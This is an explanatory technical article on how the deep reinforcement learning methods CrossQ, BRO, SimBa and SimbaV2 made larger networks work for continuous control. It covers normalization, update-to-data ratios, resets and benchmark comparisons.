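# SimBa, BRO and CrossQ: scaling up network size in deep reinforcement learning

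## Why did deep reinforcement learning use small networks?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses neural networks to make predictions and decisions. Its best-known products are AlphaGo and other game-playing systems, but researchers also use it to teach robots, mostly simulated ones, to walk, run and handle objects. These robot tasks are called continuous control because the actions are real numbers, such as joint torques, rather than choices from a list.

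For years, continuous control relied on very small networks. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the standard algorithm since 2018, uses networks with two hidden layers of 256 units by default, or about 70,000 weights each for a simple robot. By 2021, language models had billions of weights. When researchers tried larger networks for control, the agents usually performed worse. Three methods published in 2024 did better: *CrossQ* by Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, BRO (*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*) by Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, and *SimBa* by Lee, Hwang and colleagues. All three pair larger networks with normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. Larger networks took this long to work mostly because of how an agent learns.

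### The learning loop

At each time step the agent observes a state s, which for a walking robot is a list of joint angles and velocities. It takes an action a, the simulator computes the next state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, such as a number that grows with forward speed. The agent tries to get a high return, which is the sum of future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. With the usual γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37.

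The agent has two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts returns. The critic outputs Q(s,a), the return it predicts if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the actor afterwards. Every transition (s, a, r, s′) goes into a replay buffer, which in SAC holds up to a million of them. After each step, the agent draws a random batch from the buffer, corrects the critic's predictions, and shifts the actor towards actions with higher predicted returns. Most of the stored actions come from older versions of the actor. An algorithm that can learn from them is called "off-policy", and it can reuse each transition many times.

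The critic does not wait to see how an episode ends. In temporal-difference (TD) learning it moves towards the observed reward plus a prediction for the next step, by minimizing the loss

(Q(s,a) − r − γQ′(s′,a′))²

Here Q(s,a) is the current prediction, r the reward that followed, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ the action the current actor would choose in s′. Q′ is the network that supplies the next-step prediction. In SAC, it is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The sum r + γQ′(s′,a′) is the target, which the update treats as a constant.

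This resembles ordinary regression, except that the target comes from a network that is itself inaccurate and changing, whereas a photograph of a cat in supervised learning keeps the label "cat" throughout training. Suppose the reward is 1 and the true value of the next state is 100, so the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If Q′ overestimates the next state by 10, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 110 = 109.9, an error of 9.9. Once the critic has fitted that target, the target for the preceding state is off by 9.8. A hundred steps further back, more than a third of the original error remains.

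Each step also introduces new errors. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that a critic learns to predict the expected return minus the discounted sum of future TD errors. If the TD error is the same at every step, this sum is 1/(1 − γ) times that error, or 100 times at γ = 0.99.

Random errors in the critic's ratings don't cancel out, because the actor is trained to choose actions with high ratings. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's rating of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher of the two ratings is +0.5 on average. The actor drifts towards actions the critic overrates, and their inflated ratings enter the next targets, which inflates later ratings further. The data also shift, because a changed actor visits states on which the critic has had little training, and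 a bad actor fills the buffer with bad experience.

### How SAC keeps the critic stable

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced an agent that collects reward while acting as randomly as it can, which helps it explore. The version with the defaults above comes from a follow-up later that year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, and has two safeguards against runaway value estimates.

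One is the target network, the Q′ of the formula. After each update, its weights move 0.5% of the way towards the critic's, so the targets change slowly. Fujimoto and colleagues tested removing this delay on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The critic's values still settled when the actor was frozen, but they diverged when the actor was also learning. The instability therefore seems to come less from the regression than from the interaction between actor and critic.

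The other safeguard, also from Fujimoto and colleagues, is the clipped double-Q trick, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. This can make the target too low, but underestimating an action does less damage than overestimating it, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates. The trick's benefit depends on the task. Removing it from their own algorithm, TD3, cut the average return on the four-legged Ant from 4,185 to 850 but did not lower it on HalfCheetah.

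Both devices buy stability with caution. CrossQ later did without the target network, and BRO without the clipping.

### Benchmarks and two kinds of efficiency

Nearly all the evidence in this field comes from agents that start with random weights and control simulated bodies. MuJoCo is a physics engine, but the name usually refers to a handful of locomotion tasks that run on it, including Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Tasks in the DeepMind Control suite range from balancing a pole to making a dog or humanoid run. Its seven dog and humanoid tasks, on which older methods mostly failed, are called DMC-Hard. MyoSuite simulates muscles and tendons as well as bones. HumanoidBench has locomotion and manipulation tasks for a humanoid robot.

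Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs after a given number of environment steps, regardless of how much computation it uses. It matters most on real hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 steps, which took about two hours, and noted that too many falls would eventually have damaged it. Compute efficiency is how well the agent performs for a given amount of computation or running time. Before 2024, researchers usually improved sample efficiency by sacrificing compute efficiency.

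### More updates from the same data

The update-to-data (UTD) ratio, which some papers call the replay ratio, is the number of gradient updates per environment step. SAC uses a ratio of 1, which leaves a lot of the information in the replay buffer unused. Updating more often could use more of it, but when Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried SAC with 20 updates per step in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, they got poor results on Ant and Humanoid. The critic's errors fluctuated during training and differed widely between states. This unevenness is harmful because, unlike an error that is the same everywhere, it can change how the critic ranks actions.

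REDQ, a method by Chen and colleagues, uses ten critics instead of two, which makes 20 updates per environment step workable. For each update, it picks two of the ten at random and uses the lower of their estimates in the target for all ten. The actor is trained on the average of all ten estimates. In a simplified setting, Chen and colleagues proved that the average bias depends on how many critics are drawn for each target, not on the total number, so a designer can add critics to reduce noise without making the targets more pessimistic. On four MuJoCo tasks, REDQ did at least as well as MBPO, a leading method that learned a model of the environment. REDQ added critics but kept each one the same size as in SAC, with two layers of 256 units.

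Training ten critics takes a lot of computation. In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) went back to two critics and added layer normalization and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Their method, DroQ, learned about as fast per step as REDQ, and each training loop on Humanoid took 989 milliseconds, compared with 2,400 for REDQ. That speedup may depend on the set-up. When Bhatt and colleagues timed full Humanoid runs with other software and a newer graphics card, REDQ and DroQ each took about 138 minutes, while SAC took 27. Perhaps the newer set-up ran the ten small critics in parallel, so that the 20 successive updates took up most of the time.

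Frequent updates can also damage an agent's ability to learn, as *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed in two experiments. In the first, a SAC agent collected 100 transitions and trained on those alone for 100,000 updates before resuming normal training. Almost a million new transitions later, it had still not recovered. In the second, an agent with 9 updates per step failed at its task, and the researchers gave its replay buffer to a copy with new random weights. The copy learned quickly, which showed that the failed agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from them.

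The remedy is to reinitialize the networks periodically while keeping the replay buffer. When the networks were reset every 200,000 steps, performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, often to a higher level than before. Across the DeepMind Control tasks, SAC's interquartile mean (the average over the middle half of runs) rose from 501 to 656. The confidence intervals overlap, but resets also helped agents that learned from images and agents that played Atari games. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues then showed in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* that resets let agents benefit from far higher replay ratios. Their variant of SAC makes 32 updates per step.

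### Earlier attempts at larger networks

Supervised learning had its own trouble with deep networks, and a few components largely solved it:

- Layer normalization takes the features of a single example, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer.
- Batch normalization does the same for each feature across a batch of examples. After training it relies on running averages, so it works badly on inputs whose statistics differ from those it has seen.
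- A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, x + f(x). The signal, and the gradient on its way back, can then bypass the block.
- Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which discourages extreme values.

In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) replaced the small actor and critic in a SAC-based agent with deeper networks that had layer normalization and residual connections. The agent learned 15 DeepMind Control tasks from images, and they left its image-processing layers unchanged. Performance fell on many tasks, sometimes to almost nothing.

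The usual explanation was that an agent sees so little data that a large network overfits by memorizing it. If so, the larger critic should have had a lower loss on the replay buffer. Bjorck and colleagues checked this on a task where the large network failed, and found that its loss was much higher and its gradients grew and spiked. They concluded that unstable training caused the failure. The check covers only one task and five runs, and TD loss is hard to interpret because it also rises whenever the targets grow very large. Nor does the result contradict the experiments with resets, in which small networks overfitted under many updates. But it does suggest that the shortage of data was not what kept networks small. Later measurements also suggest instability. On the dog tasks, Nauman and colleagues found that a plain critic's predictions averaged 120,000, compared with 58 for their normalized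 one.

To improve the actor, the agent sends a gradient backwards through the critic, and each layer can amplify it. Four layers that each stretch their input by up to a factor of 3 can together amplify a signal 81 times. Spectral normalization caps each layer's factor at 1 by dividing its weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Bjorck and colleagues applied this to all but the first and last layers, and the deep networks began to learn. A second agent, based on the older algorithm DDPG, scored 404 on the task "hopper stand" with the small network, 3 with the large one, and 797 with the large one plus spectral normalization. For the SAC-based agent, a training step took about 28% longer, a modest increase because image processing already accounted for most of the computation.

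The other main attempt used Atari games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps per game, roughly two hours of play. The best earlier agent of this type performed best at one to two times the standard network width, and its performance collapsed at greater widths. The paper's own agent, BBF, kept improving up to four times the standard width. Its interquartile mean passed the human reference score, though it did not reach human level on every game.

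BBF needed more than a wider network. It used a 15-layer residual network, stronger resets, weight decay, an extra training task of predicting its own future features, and a schedule that changed how far the targets extended into the future. Target networks, which several earlier Atari agents had dropped as unnecessary, became critical once the network was large. Even so, a BBF run used only half of one A100 graphics card for 10 hours, while EfficientZero, a model-based agent of similar strength, used four graphics cards and about 512 processor cores for 8.5 hours.

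Nauman and colleagues note that researchers could not simply apply this recipe to robot control, because the recipe relies on discrete actions. An Atari agent can choose from a short list of joystick moves by picking the one the critic rates highest. Continuous torques cannot be listed this way, so a separate actor has to find good actions by following the critic's gradient, which is where Bjorck and colleagues had located the instability.

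## How did CrossQ and BRO make larger critics work?

CrossQ and BRO start from SAC and enlarge the critic, but keep the actor's hidden layers 256 units wide. To stabilize the larger critic, CrossQ uses batch normalization, while BRO uses layer normalization and several other changes to the algorithm.

### CrossQ

CrossQ removes the target network, adds batch normalization to the critic, and widens the critic's two hidden layers from 256 to 2,048 units each. The matrix between those layers grows 64-fold, from about 65,000 weights to 4.2 million. CrossQ keeps most of SAC, including the two critics, the use of the lower of their estimates in the training target, and the single critic update per environment step.

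Batch normalization had a bad reputation in this field. When Hiraoka and colleagues used it in the critic, training failed, which is why DroQ uses layer normalization instead. The trouble comes from the two batches the critic processes in each update. The first has pairs (s,a) from the replay buffer, with actions chosen by older versions of the actor, while the second has pairs (s′,a′), with actions chosen by the current actor. The states in the two batches are similar but the actions are not, so the features inside the network have different means and variances.

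Suppose a feature has mean 0 in the replay batch and mean 4 in the next-action batch, with variance 1 in each. In SAC, the target network processes the next-action batch. If it uses batch normalization, it normalizes with running averages copied from the critic, which come only from replay batches. Subtracting 0 and dividing by 1 leaves the next-action mean at 4, four standard deviations from the mean of the values the later layers were trained on. The next-step prediction is therefore an extrapolation, and it is used directly in the training target.

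Normalizing each batch by its own statistics causes a different problem, because it sets the feature's mean to 0 in both batches and so removes the average difference between old and new actions.

CrossQ joins the replay batch and the next-action batch and sends them through the critic in a single forward pass, so both are normalized with the same mean and variance. If the batches have means of 0 and 4 and each has a variance of 1, the joint mean is 2. The joint variance is 1 + 2² = 5, because each batch's mean lies 2 away from the joint mean. With a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24, normalization moves the replay batch's mean to (0 − 2)/2.24 ≈ −0.89 and the next-action batch's mean to +0.89. The batches remain distinct, and both lie in the range on which the critic trains. CrossQ then splits the outputs and treats the next-step predictions as constants, as in SAC. This takes only a few lines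 of code because there is no target network and the same critic evaluates both batches.

An earlier paper, *CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019), applied joint statistics to DDPG and TD3, two older relatives of SAC. DDPG without a target network learned none of four MuJoCo tasks, but adding joint statistics let it learn all four and outperform the original DDPG, which has a target network. For TD3, an equal mix of the two batches gave no consistent gain, and the method needed running averages and a 99% weight on the replay batch. In a test on a fixed set of stored experience, subtracting the joint mean was enough to stop the predictions from diverging. A likely reason is that features with a large common component tie Q(s,a) and Q(s′,a′) together, so every correction to the prediction also moves its target.

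Bhatt and colleagues compared CrossQ with SAC, REDQ and DroQ on six MuJoCo tasks, with 10 random seeds each. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the learning curves of CrossQ and REDQ overlapped. On Ant, REDQ learned faster at first and CrossQ caught up. CrossQ had a clear lead only on the two hardest tasks, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. The results support the claim in the conference version's abstract that CrossQ "matches or surpasses" the best earlier methods in sample efficiency.

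The saving in computation was larger. Over 300,000 steps, CrossQ made 300,000 critic updates, while REDQ and DroQ made 6 million at 20 updates per step. On Humanoid, that meant about 35 minutes instead of 138. The claimed fourfold speedup applies to the two humanoid tasks; on the other four, CrossQ was 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast. CrossQ's value estimates were generally at least as biased as REDQ's, so fast learning did not require the low bias that REDQ was designed to achieve.

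CrossQ's extra width accounts for the smaller part of its gain. With 256 units per layer, CrossQ stayed competitive with the full version on four of the six tasks and trained about as fast as SAC. Without batch normalization, training diverged. Replacing it with layer normalization also kept training stable without a target network, but the agent learned more slowly.

Ordinary SAC diverges without a target network, which makes it hard to separate the effect of removing that network from the effect of adding batch normalization. Bhatt and colleagues found that SAC doesn't diverge if the critic uses the tanh function, which keeps every unit's output between −1 and 1. With this change, removing the target network helped slightly. Adding batch normalization but keeping the target network made the agent fail completely on half of the tasks, as the argument about mismatched batches would suggest.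 Adding batch normalization and removing the target network gave the best overall result.

### The parts of BRO

BRO keeps the target network. Its layer normalization has no difficulty with mismatched batches, because it normalizes each example separately.

BRO's critic architecture, BroNet, begins with a 512-unit layer, followed by layer normalization and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Next come two residual blocks, each with two 512-unit layers and layer normalization after each layer. A final linear layer produces the output. Nauman and colleagues give the size as about 5 million parameters. The layer widths imply only about 1.2 million for one network, so the figure seems to cover both critics and their target copies. A single CrossQ critic has fewer layers but is larger than a single BroNet critic, with more than 4 million weights.

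BRO makes 10 updates per environment step. It uses weight decay and resets to protect the networks from the damage that frequent updates can do. The resets come after 15,000, 50,000 and 250,000 steps, and then every 250,000 steps.

BRO's remaining changes concern the value estimates. Its distributional critic predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single average. It represents the distribution with 100 quantiles, so about one return in ten should fall below the tenth quantile. BRO also drops the clipped double-Q trick. If the two critics estimate an action's value at 90 and 110, SAC uses 90 in the target, while BRO uses the average, 100. Nauman and colleagues found that this raised performance without causing overestimation, presumably because regularizing the critic already limits it and the extra pessimism only slows learning.

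Finally, BRO has a second, optimistic actor, which chooses the actions in the environment. It learns from the average rating plus a bonus that grows with the gap between the critics' ratings. At the initial setting, the bonus is half the gap, so the action above would count as 110. The ratings tend to differ for actions the agent has little experience with, so the bonus steers exploration towards them. The first actor learns from the plain average and supplies the actions a′ in the targets. A penalty keeps the two actors similar.

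### BRO's results

Nauman and colleagues tested BRO on 40 tasks: 15 from the DeepMind Control suite, 10 from MyoSuite, and 15 from MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. They picked tasks on which earlier methods had left the most room for improvement. The table gives the interquartile mean score after 1 million steps, where 1 is the best possible. They used published results for TD-MPC2, a leading method that learns a model of the environment, and ran every other method with 10 seeds.

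| Method | All 40 tasks | DMC-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| BRO (UTD 10) | 0.945 | 0.864 |
| BRO Fast (UTD 2) | 0.878 | 0.772 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.842 | 0.527 |
| SAC with resets (UTD 32) | 0.595 | 0.099 |
| SAC (UTD 2) | 0.316 | 0.155 |
| CrossQ (UTD 1) | 0.042 | 0.040 |

TD-MPC2 took about 2.5 times as many steps to reach BRO's level on the dog and humanoid tasks of DMC-Hard, but it was ahead of BRO for the first 200,000 steps on MetaWorld. D'Oro and colleagues' SAC with resets did no better than ordinary SAC on DMC-Hard, despite making 16 times as many updates. BRO Fast differs from BRO only in its UTD ratio and took about as long to run as SAC.

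### Larger critics or more updates?

BRO's design is based on more than 15,000 training runs. One set tested every combination of five critic sizes, from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, and five UTD ratios, from 1 to 15, on ten tasks with ten seeds each. Increasing either the critic size or the UTD ratio helped, and the two worked well together, but size had the stronger effect. A 26-million-parameter critic with 1 update per step did significantly better than a small critic with 15, in a third of the time. A 5-million-parameter critic with 1 update per step also beat a 1-million-parameter critic with 15, and ran five times as fast.

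The largest critic at UTD 1 trains faster than the smallest at UTD 15 because a graphics card can do most of the multiplications in a larger layer at the same time. Updates have to run one after another, so 15 of them take about 15 times as long as one. Multiplying parameters by updates gives a rough measure of the arithmetic, which is 26 million for the largest critic and about 8 million for the smallest. The largest critic therefore does about three times as much arithmetic in a third of the time. On a processor with little parallel capacity, such as a small robot's onboard computer, it might not be faster.

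Performance levelled off at about 5 million parameters, and the critic with 26 million did about as well. Nauman and colleagues compare this to the diminishing returns of larger models in supervised learning. But at 5 million parameters BRO already had more than 90% of the maximum score on these ten tasks, so the plateau may be due more to the limited room for improvement on the tasks than to the networks.

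### What BRO's gains depend on

BRO needed both a larger critic and its other changes to SAC. When Nauman and colleagues put BroNet into ordinary SAC, it performed poorly. Their best SAC agent, across all the architectures and sizes they tried, reached about 25% of the maximum score, compared with more than 90% for BRO. BRO's performance fell most when they shrank the critic to standard size, restored clipped double-Q, or cut the UTD ratio to 1. Removing the optimistic actor reduced performance by about 10%. The target network helped slightly overall, with most of the gain coming from a few tasks.

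The choice of architecture mattered most on the dog tasks. Nauman and colleagues ran BRO there with BroNet, with the spectral normalization network of Bjorck and colleagues, and with a plain network:

| | BroNet | Spectral normalization | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return (maximum 1,000) | 764 | 74 | 167 |
| Size of gradients | 36 | 88 | 96,100 |
| Average predicted value | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
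| TD error | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60.3 million |

Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 a state's value can be at most about 100, not counting SAC's bonus for acting randomly. The plain network's predictions were more than a thousand times too high. Controlling the gradients had made deep networks work for Bjorck and colleagues, but it was not enough here. Spectral normalization kept gradients and predictions fairly moderate, but the critic could not fit its targets and the agent scored even lower than with the plain network.

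BroNet's advantage seems to come mainly from layer normalization. A simple stack of five layers with layer normalization performed about as well as BroNet on average across ten tasks. BroNet's residual connections helped mostly on complex tasks such as dog locomotion.

Several of BRO's refinements made little difference once the critic had 26 million parameters. The quantile critic, optimistic exploration and a reduced batch size all helped smaller critics but not this one, and the large critic without resets nearly matched BRO with resets. Nauman and colleagues conclude that a large critic can replace much of the specialized design. The maximum score could also explain part of this, since an agent close to it has little left to gain from any refinement.

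Enlarging the actor helped much less than enlarging the critic, and sometimes lowered performance. Some techniques that had worked for BBF on Atari didn't help much either. Targets that reach several steps into the future brought no improvement, and changing settings on a schedule brought very little.

### CrossQ with weight normalization

CrossQ's score of 0.042 in the BRO comparison is hard to reconcile with its results on MuJoCo. The comparison was not quite even, because SAC ran with tuned settings and CrossQ with its published ones. Nauman and colleagues add that CrossQ's developers had tested it on only a few DeepMind Control tasks and had used different software to connect to them. CrossQ scored higher than SAC on MyoSuite, 0.474 to 0.276.

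Tuning did not remove the problem, however. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025), which two of CrossQ's developers co-wrote, searched over learning rates and network sizes and still found CrossQ unreliable on DeepMind Control and MyoSuite. More updates did not consistently help either. The paper's first version reports that going from 1 update per step to 5 made training unstable on "dog stand", changed little on "dog trot", and helped on "humanoid walk" only enough to catch up with SAC.

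They trace the brittleness to growing weights. Batch normalization divides out the scale of a layer's features, so multiplying the layer's weights by a factor c leaves the critic's output unchanged, while the gradient shrinks by the same factor:

f(cw) = f(w), ∇f(cw) = ∇f(w)/c

When normalization follows a layer, doubling the length of the layer's weights halves their gradient. With plain gradient descent, each update is then a quarter as large relative to the weights. CrossQ uses the Adam optimizer, which evens out the size of gradients, so the relative size of each update falls by only about half. The effective learning rate therefore drops as the weights grow, although the nominal rate stays the same.

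The same property makes the weights grow. Lengthening them does not change the output, so the gradient has no component in their direction. A plain gradient step is therefore at right angles to the weights and lengthens them, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of its other sides. The weights grow faster with more updates per environment step, which Palenicek and colleagues measured in CrossQ's critics. They also found an increase in the share of dead units, which no longer respond to any input.

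Their remedy is weight normalization, which rescales the weights in the critic's first two layers to length 1 after every update. The rescaling does not change the critic's output, because of the batch normalization, but it keeps the effective learning rate steady. The output layer has no batch normalization after it, so the method applies weight decay there instead. A softer penalty on large weights throughout the critic worked less well at every strength they tried.

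Palenicek and colleagues also brought back the target network. Both it and the critic process the joint batch and compute their own statistics from it, which avoids the mismatch that CrossQ had solved by removing the target network. Removing weight normalization hurt performance the most, and on MyoSuite the agent often learned nothing useful without it. On DeepMind Control, removing the target network hurt almost as much. That was CrossQ's first change to SAC, and it had looked harmless on MuJoCo, but it evidently doesn't suit every benchmark.

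Growing weights may not be the whole explanation. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (Palenicek, Vogt and Peters, 2025), a shorter companion paper, also links poor runs to value estimates that fluctuate and explode. The first version of the longer paper rejects that link, because CrossQ failed to learn reliably on "dog stand" at 5 updates per step even though the errors in its value estimates stayed fairly uniform.

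On 25 tasks from DeepMind Control and MyoSuite, CrossQ with weight normalization outperformed BRO when both made 2 updates per step. With 5 updates per step, it was competitive with BRO at 10, without resets or a second actor. In the companion paper's tests on DeepMind Control, it did clearly worse than BRO on two tasks, hopper hop and pendulum swingup. The comparison uses BRO's published results, and some settings differ. For example, BRO chose a new action at every simulator step, while CrossQ with weight normalization held each action for two steps.

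Palenicek and colleagues put their network at about 600,000 parameters, compared with 5 million for BRO. The gap between individual critics is smaller, with at most 0.4 million weights in theirs and roughly 1.2 million in BRO's. Reaching BRO's level of performance on these tasks therefore did not require a critic as large as BRO's.

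## What does SimBa change, and why does it work?

SimBa is a network design that can replace the actor and critic in an existing algorithm. BRO needed several changes to SAC besides a larger critic, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to get similar gains with SimBa by changing only the network. They credit its success to a bias toward simple functions, while papers on its successors, SimbaV2 and XQC, give more weight to stable training.

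### From observation to prediction

An observation mixes quantities on very different scales. If a joint angle varies by 1 and a velocity by 50, the velocity dominates the first layer. SimBa therefore keeps a running mean μ and variance σ² for every number in the observation o, and rescales it to

ō = (o − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many software packages rescale an observation when it arrives and store the result, so the same observation can have different values in the replay buffer depending on when the agent met it. SimBa avoids this by rescaling with the current statistics when it uses an observation. On DMC-Hard, this worked better than batch normalization, layer normalization and three other alternatives, and as well as statistics computed in advance from expert data.

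A linear layer turns the rescaled observation into a vector x, which has 512 features in the critic and 128 in the actor. The vector then passes through residual blocks, two in the critic and one in the actor. Each block computes

x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

The MLP has two layers with a ReLU between them. The first layer expands the features fourfold and the second shrinks them back. Each block only adds to x, so the input has a purely linear route past all the blocks, whereas BroNet has a ReLU on that route. Another layer normalization follows the last block and prevents predictions from exploding just because the features have grown. A final linear layer then outputs the action distribution or the predicted return. A SimBa critic has about 4.5 million weights, nearly all in the two blocks.

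### What SimBa achieved

Lee and colleagues trained SAC agents on three humanoid tasks with actor and critic networks of increasing width, from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. Performance fell as plain networks grew, but kept rising as SimBa networks did.

On DMC-Hard, SimBa raised SAC's average return from 136 to 706 out of 1,000. The SimBa agent also used weight decay and dropped clipped double-Q on these tasks, while plain SAC ran with its own recommended settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole gain. But a plain network of the same size as SimBa scored 550 points less, roughly the level of standard SAC. Increasing size without the right architecture therefore gained almost nothing. Adding only residual connections to the plain network raised its score by 50 points and adding only layer normalization raised it by 150, so most of the gain came from observation normalization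 or from combining the components.

SimBa also improved DDPG by 480 points and the model-based TD-MPC2 by 170. In TD-MPC2, Lee and colleagues replaced only the encoder and kept the number of parameters the same, so none of that gain came from a larger network.

When Lee and colleagues put BroNet and the spectral normalization network of Bjorck and colleagues into SAC, both improved with size, though less than SimBa. This is surprising because Nauman and colleagues had found that SAC performed poorly with either network. The difference could be due to the observation normalization that Lee and colleagues gave every network, or to the lack of clipping in their SAC agent on these tasks. Restoring the clipping was among the changes that hurt BRO most.

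Across 51 tasks, SAC with SimBa performed about as well as BRO Fast. It scored 706 to BRO Fast's 693 on DMC-Hard and 823 to 834 on the easier DeepMind Control tasks, and it did better on HumanoidBench. TD-MPC2 beat both on HumanoidBench but used 2.5 times as much computation as SimBa. SimBa's advantage over plain SAC grew with the number of values in the observation.

SimBa also helped in two experiments outside standard off-policy control. The first used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from fresh experience. In a billion training steps on Craftax, a survival game, PPO learned to make iron tools and defeat difficult enemies sooner with SimBa. The second used METRA, a method that learns varied movements without a task reward. With SimBa, its simulated humanoid covered more ground.

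Widening the critic generally helped more than deepening it, and enlarging the actor tended to reduce performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the actor has a simpler function to learn and that extra depth makes the critic's function more complex.

### The simplicity-bias score

Large networks in supervised learning can fit complex patterns, but they tend to learn simple ones. Lee and colleagues argue that SimBa strengthens this tendency and so keeps a large critic from overfitting.

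To measure it, they give a network random weights and feed it a 300 × 300 grid of two-dimensional inputs, with coordinates from −100 to 100. The outputs form a grayscale image, which a Fourier transform splits into waves. Gradual shading consists of low frequencies and fine speckle of high ones. The complexity of the network f is its average frequency k, weighted by the strength f̃(k) of each wave:

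c(f) = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

The simplicity score is the average of 1/c(f) over 100 random initializations. Suppose an image has a wave of strength 3 at frequency 1 and one of strength 1 at frequency 5. Its complexity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 2, and its score is 0.5. If the two waves were equally strong, the complexity would be 3 and the score 0.33.

SimBa had a higher score than BroNet, the spectral normalization network and the plain network. Across 12 architectures of about 4.5 million parameters, the score's correlation with return on DMC-Hard was 0.54, so it accounts for about 29% of the variation in return. Among the architectures with observation normalization, the correlation was 0.79. Eight of the 12 architectures are partial versions of SimBa, so they are far from independent tests.

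The score is also misleading for observation normalization, an important component. Removing it hurt performance considerably but raised the score. Lee and colleagues suspect that the evenly spaced test inputs hide the benefit of normalization, which is designed for uneven inputs. This is plausible, but the same objection applies to the measurement in general, because the test inputs differ from real observations. A dog observation has 223 numbers, while a test input has two, and after rescaling most of the 223 should lie within a few units of zero.

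Another weakness is that the score is measured on untrained networks. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a network's initial complexity predicted its complexity after training, but they did not measure the trained critics. *XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) objects that no theory connects the score to sample efficiency or generalization. Layer normalization and residual connections also stabilize training as well as raising the score, so the correlation could appear even if simplicity made no difference.

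### SimbaV2 and steady norms

Much of the SimBa team later studied training stability. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked the norms, or lengths, of the features, weights and gradients in SimBa's critic and found that they fluctuated widely during training. The effective learning rate, which they define as the gradient norm divided by the weight norm, rose in the encoder and fell in the output layers. A single nominal learning rate cannot suit both parts if their effective rates drift in opposite directions.

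SimbaV2 keeps its weight and feature vectors at length 1. It rescales every weight vector after each update, much as CrossQ with weight normalization does in its first two layers, and it rescales the features instead of using layer normalization. It also combines each block's input and output with a learned weighted average instead of a sum, then rescales the result.

Rescaling the observation in the same way would lose information, because [1, 0] and [2, 0] would both become [1, 0]. SimbaV2 therefore appends a constant, 3 by default, before rescaling. [1, 0, 3] and [2, 0, 3] then become [0.32, 0, 0.95] and [0.55, 0, 0.83], which remain distinct.

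Two further changes keep the gradients steady. First, SimbaV2 uses a distributional critic, which assigns a probability to each value on a fixed grid of returns and is trained with a cross-entropy-type loss, like a classifier. Second, it divides rewards by the running standard deviation of the return, so that tasks with large and small rewards produce similar gradients, and limits the scaled returns to the range of the grid. Nauman and colleagues had tried a distributional critic in BRO, but many runs failed to finish. BRO's lack of a limit on returns may have been one reason, since removing the limit from SimbaV2 made learning collapse on some easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

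The SimbaV2 paper compares methods on 57 tasks after 1 million steps. All methods in the table made at most 2 updates per step. MuJoCo scores are normalized so that TD3 scores 1.

| Method | MuJoCo (5 tasks) | DMC-Easy (21) | DMC-Hard (7) | MyoSuite (10) | HumanoidBench (14) | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | 1.617 | 0.874 | 0.729 | 0.847 | 0.776 | 0.892 |
| SimBa | 1.147 | 0.864 | 0.706 | 0.743 | 0.606 | 0.780 |
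| TD-MPC2 | 1.040 | 0.889 | 0.465 | 0.650 | 0.710 | 0.749 |
| BRO | 1.101 | 0.861 | 0.693 | 0.714 | 0.468 | 0.731 |
| SAC | 0.934 | 0.762 | 0.136 | 0.607 | 0.279 | 0.554 |
| CrossQ | 1.475 | – | – | – | – | – |

CrossQ came last in BRO's comparison, but it is well ahead of BRO and SimBa on MuJoCo, the benchmark on which its developers mainly tested it. The ranking of these methods evidently depends a lot on the choice of tasks. SimbaV2's lead over SimBa is also uneven, with nearly two fifths of it coming from the five MuJoCo tasks and almost none from the 28 DeepMind Control tasks.

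Lee and colleagues ran ablations with three seeds, in which the full agent had an overall score of 0.892. The score fell most, to 0.809, when they did not rescale the observation to length 1, and it fell to 0.810 when they left out the appended constant. The agent scored 0.846 with an ordinary critic trained on a squared-error loss and 0.852 without reward scaling. A variant with the distributional critic and reward scaling but without the unit-length constraints did not improve at higher UTD ratios, which is the most direct evidence that the constraints themselves help.

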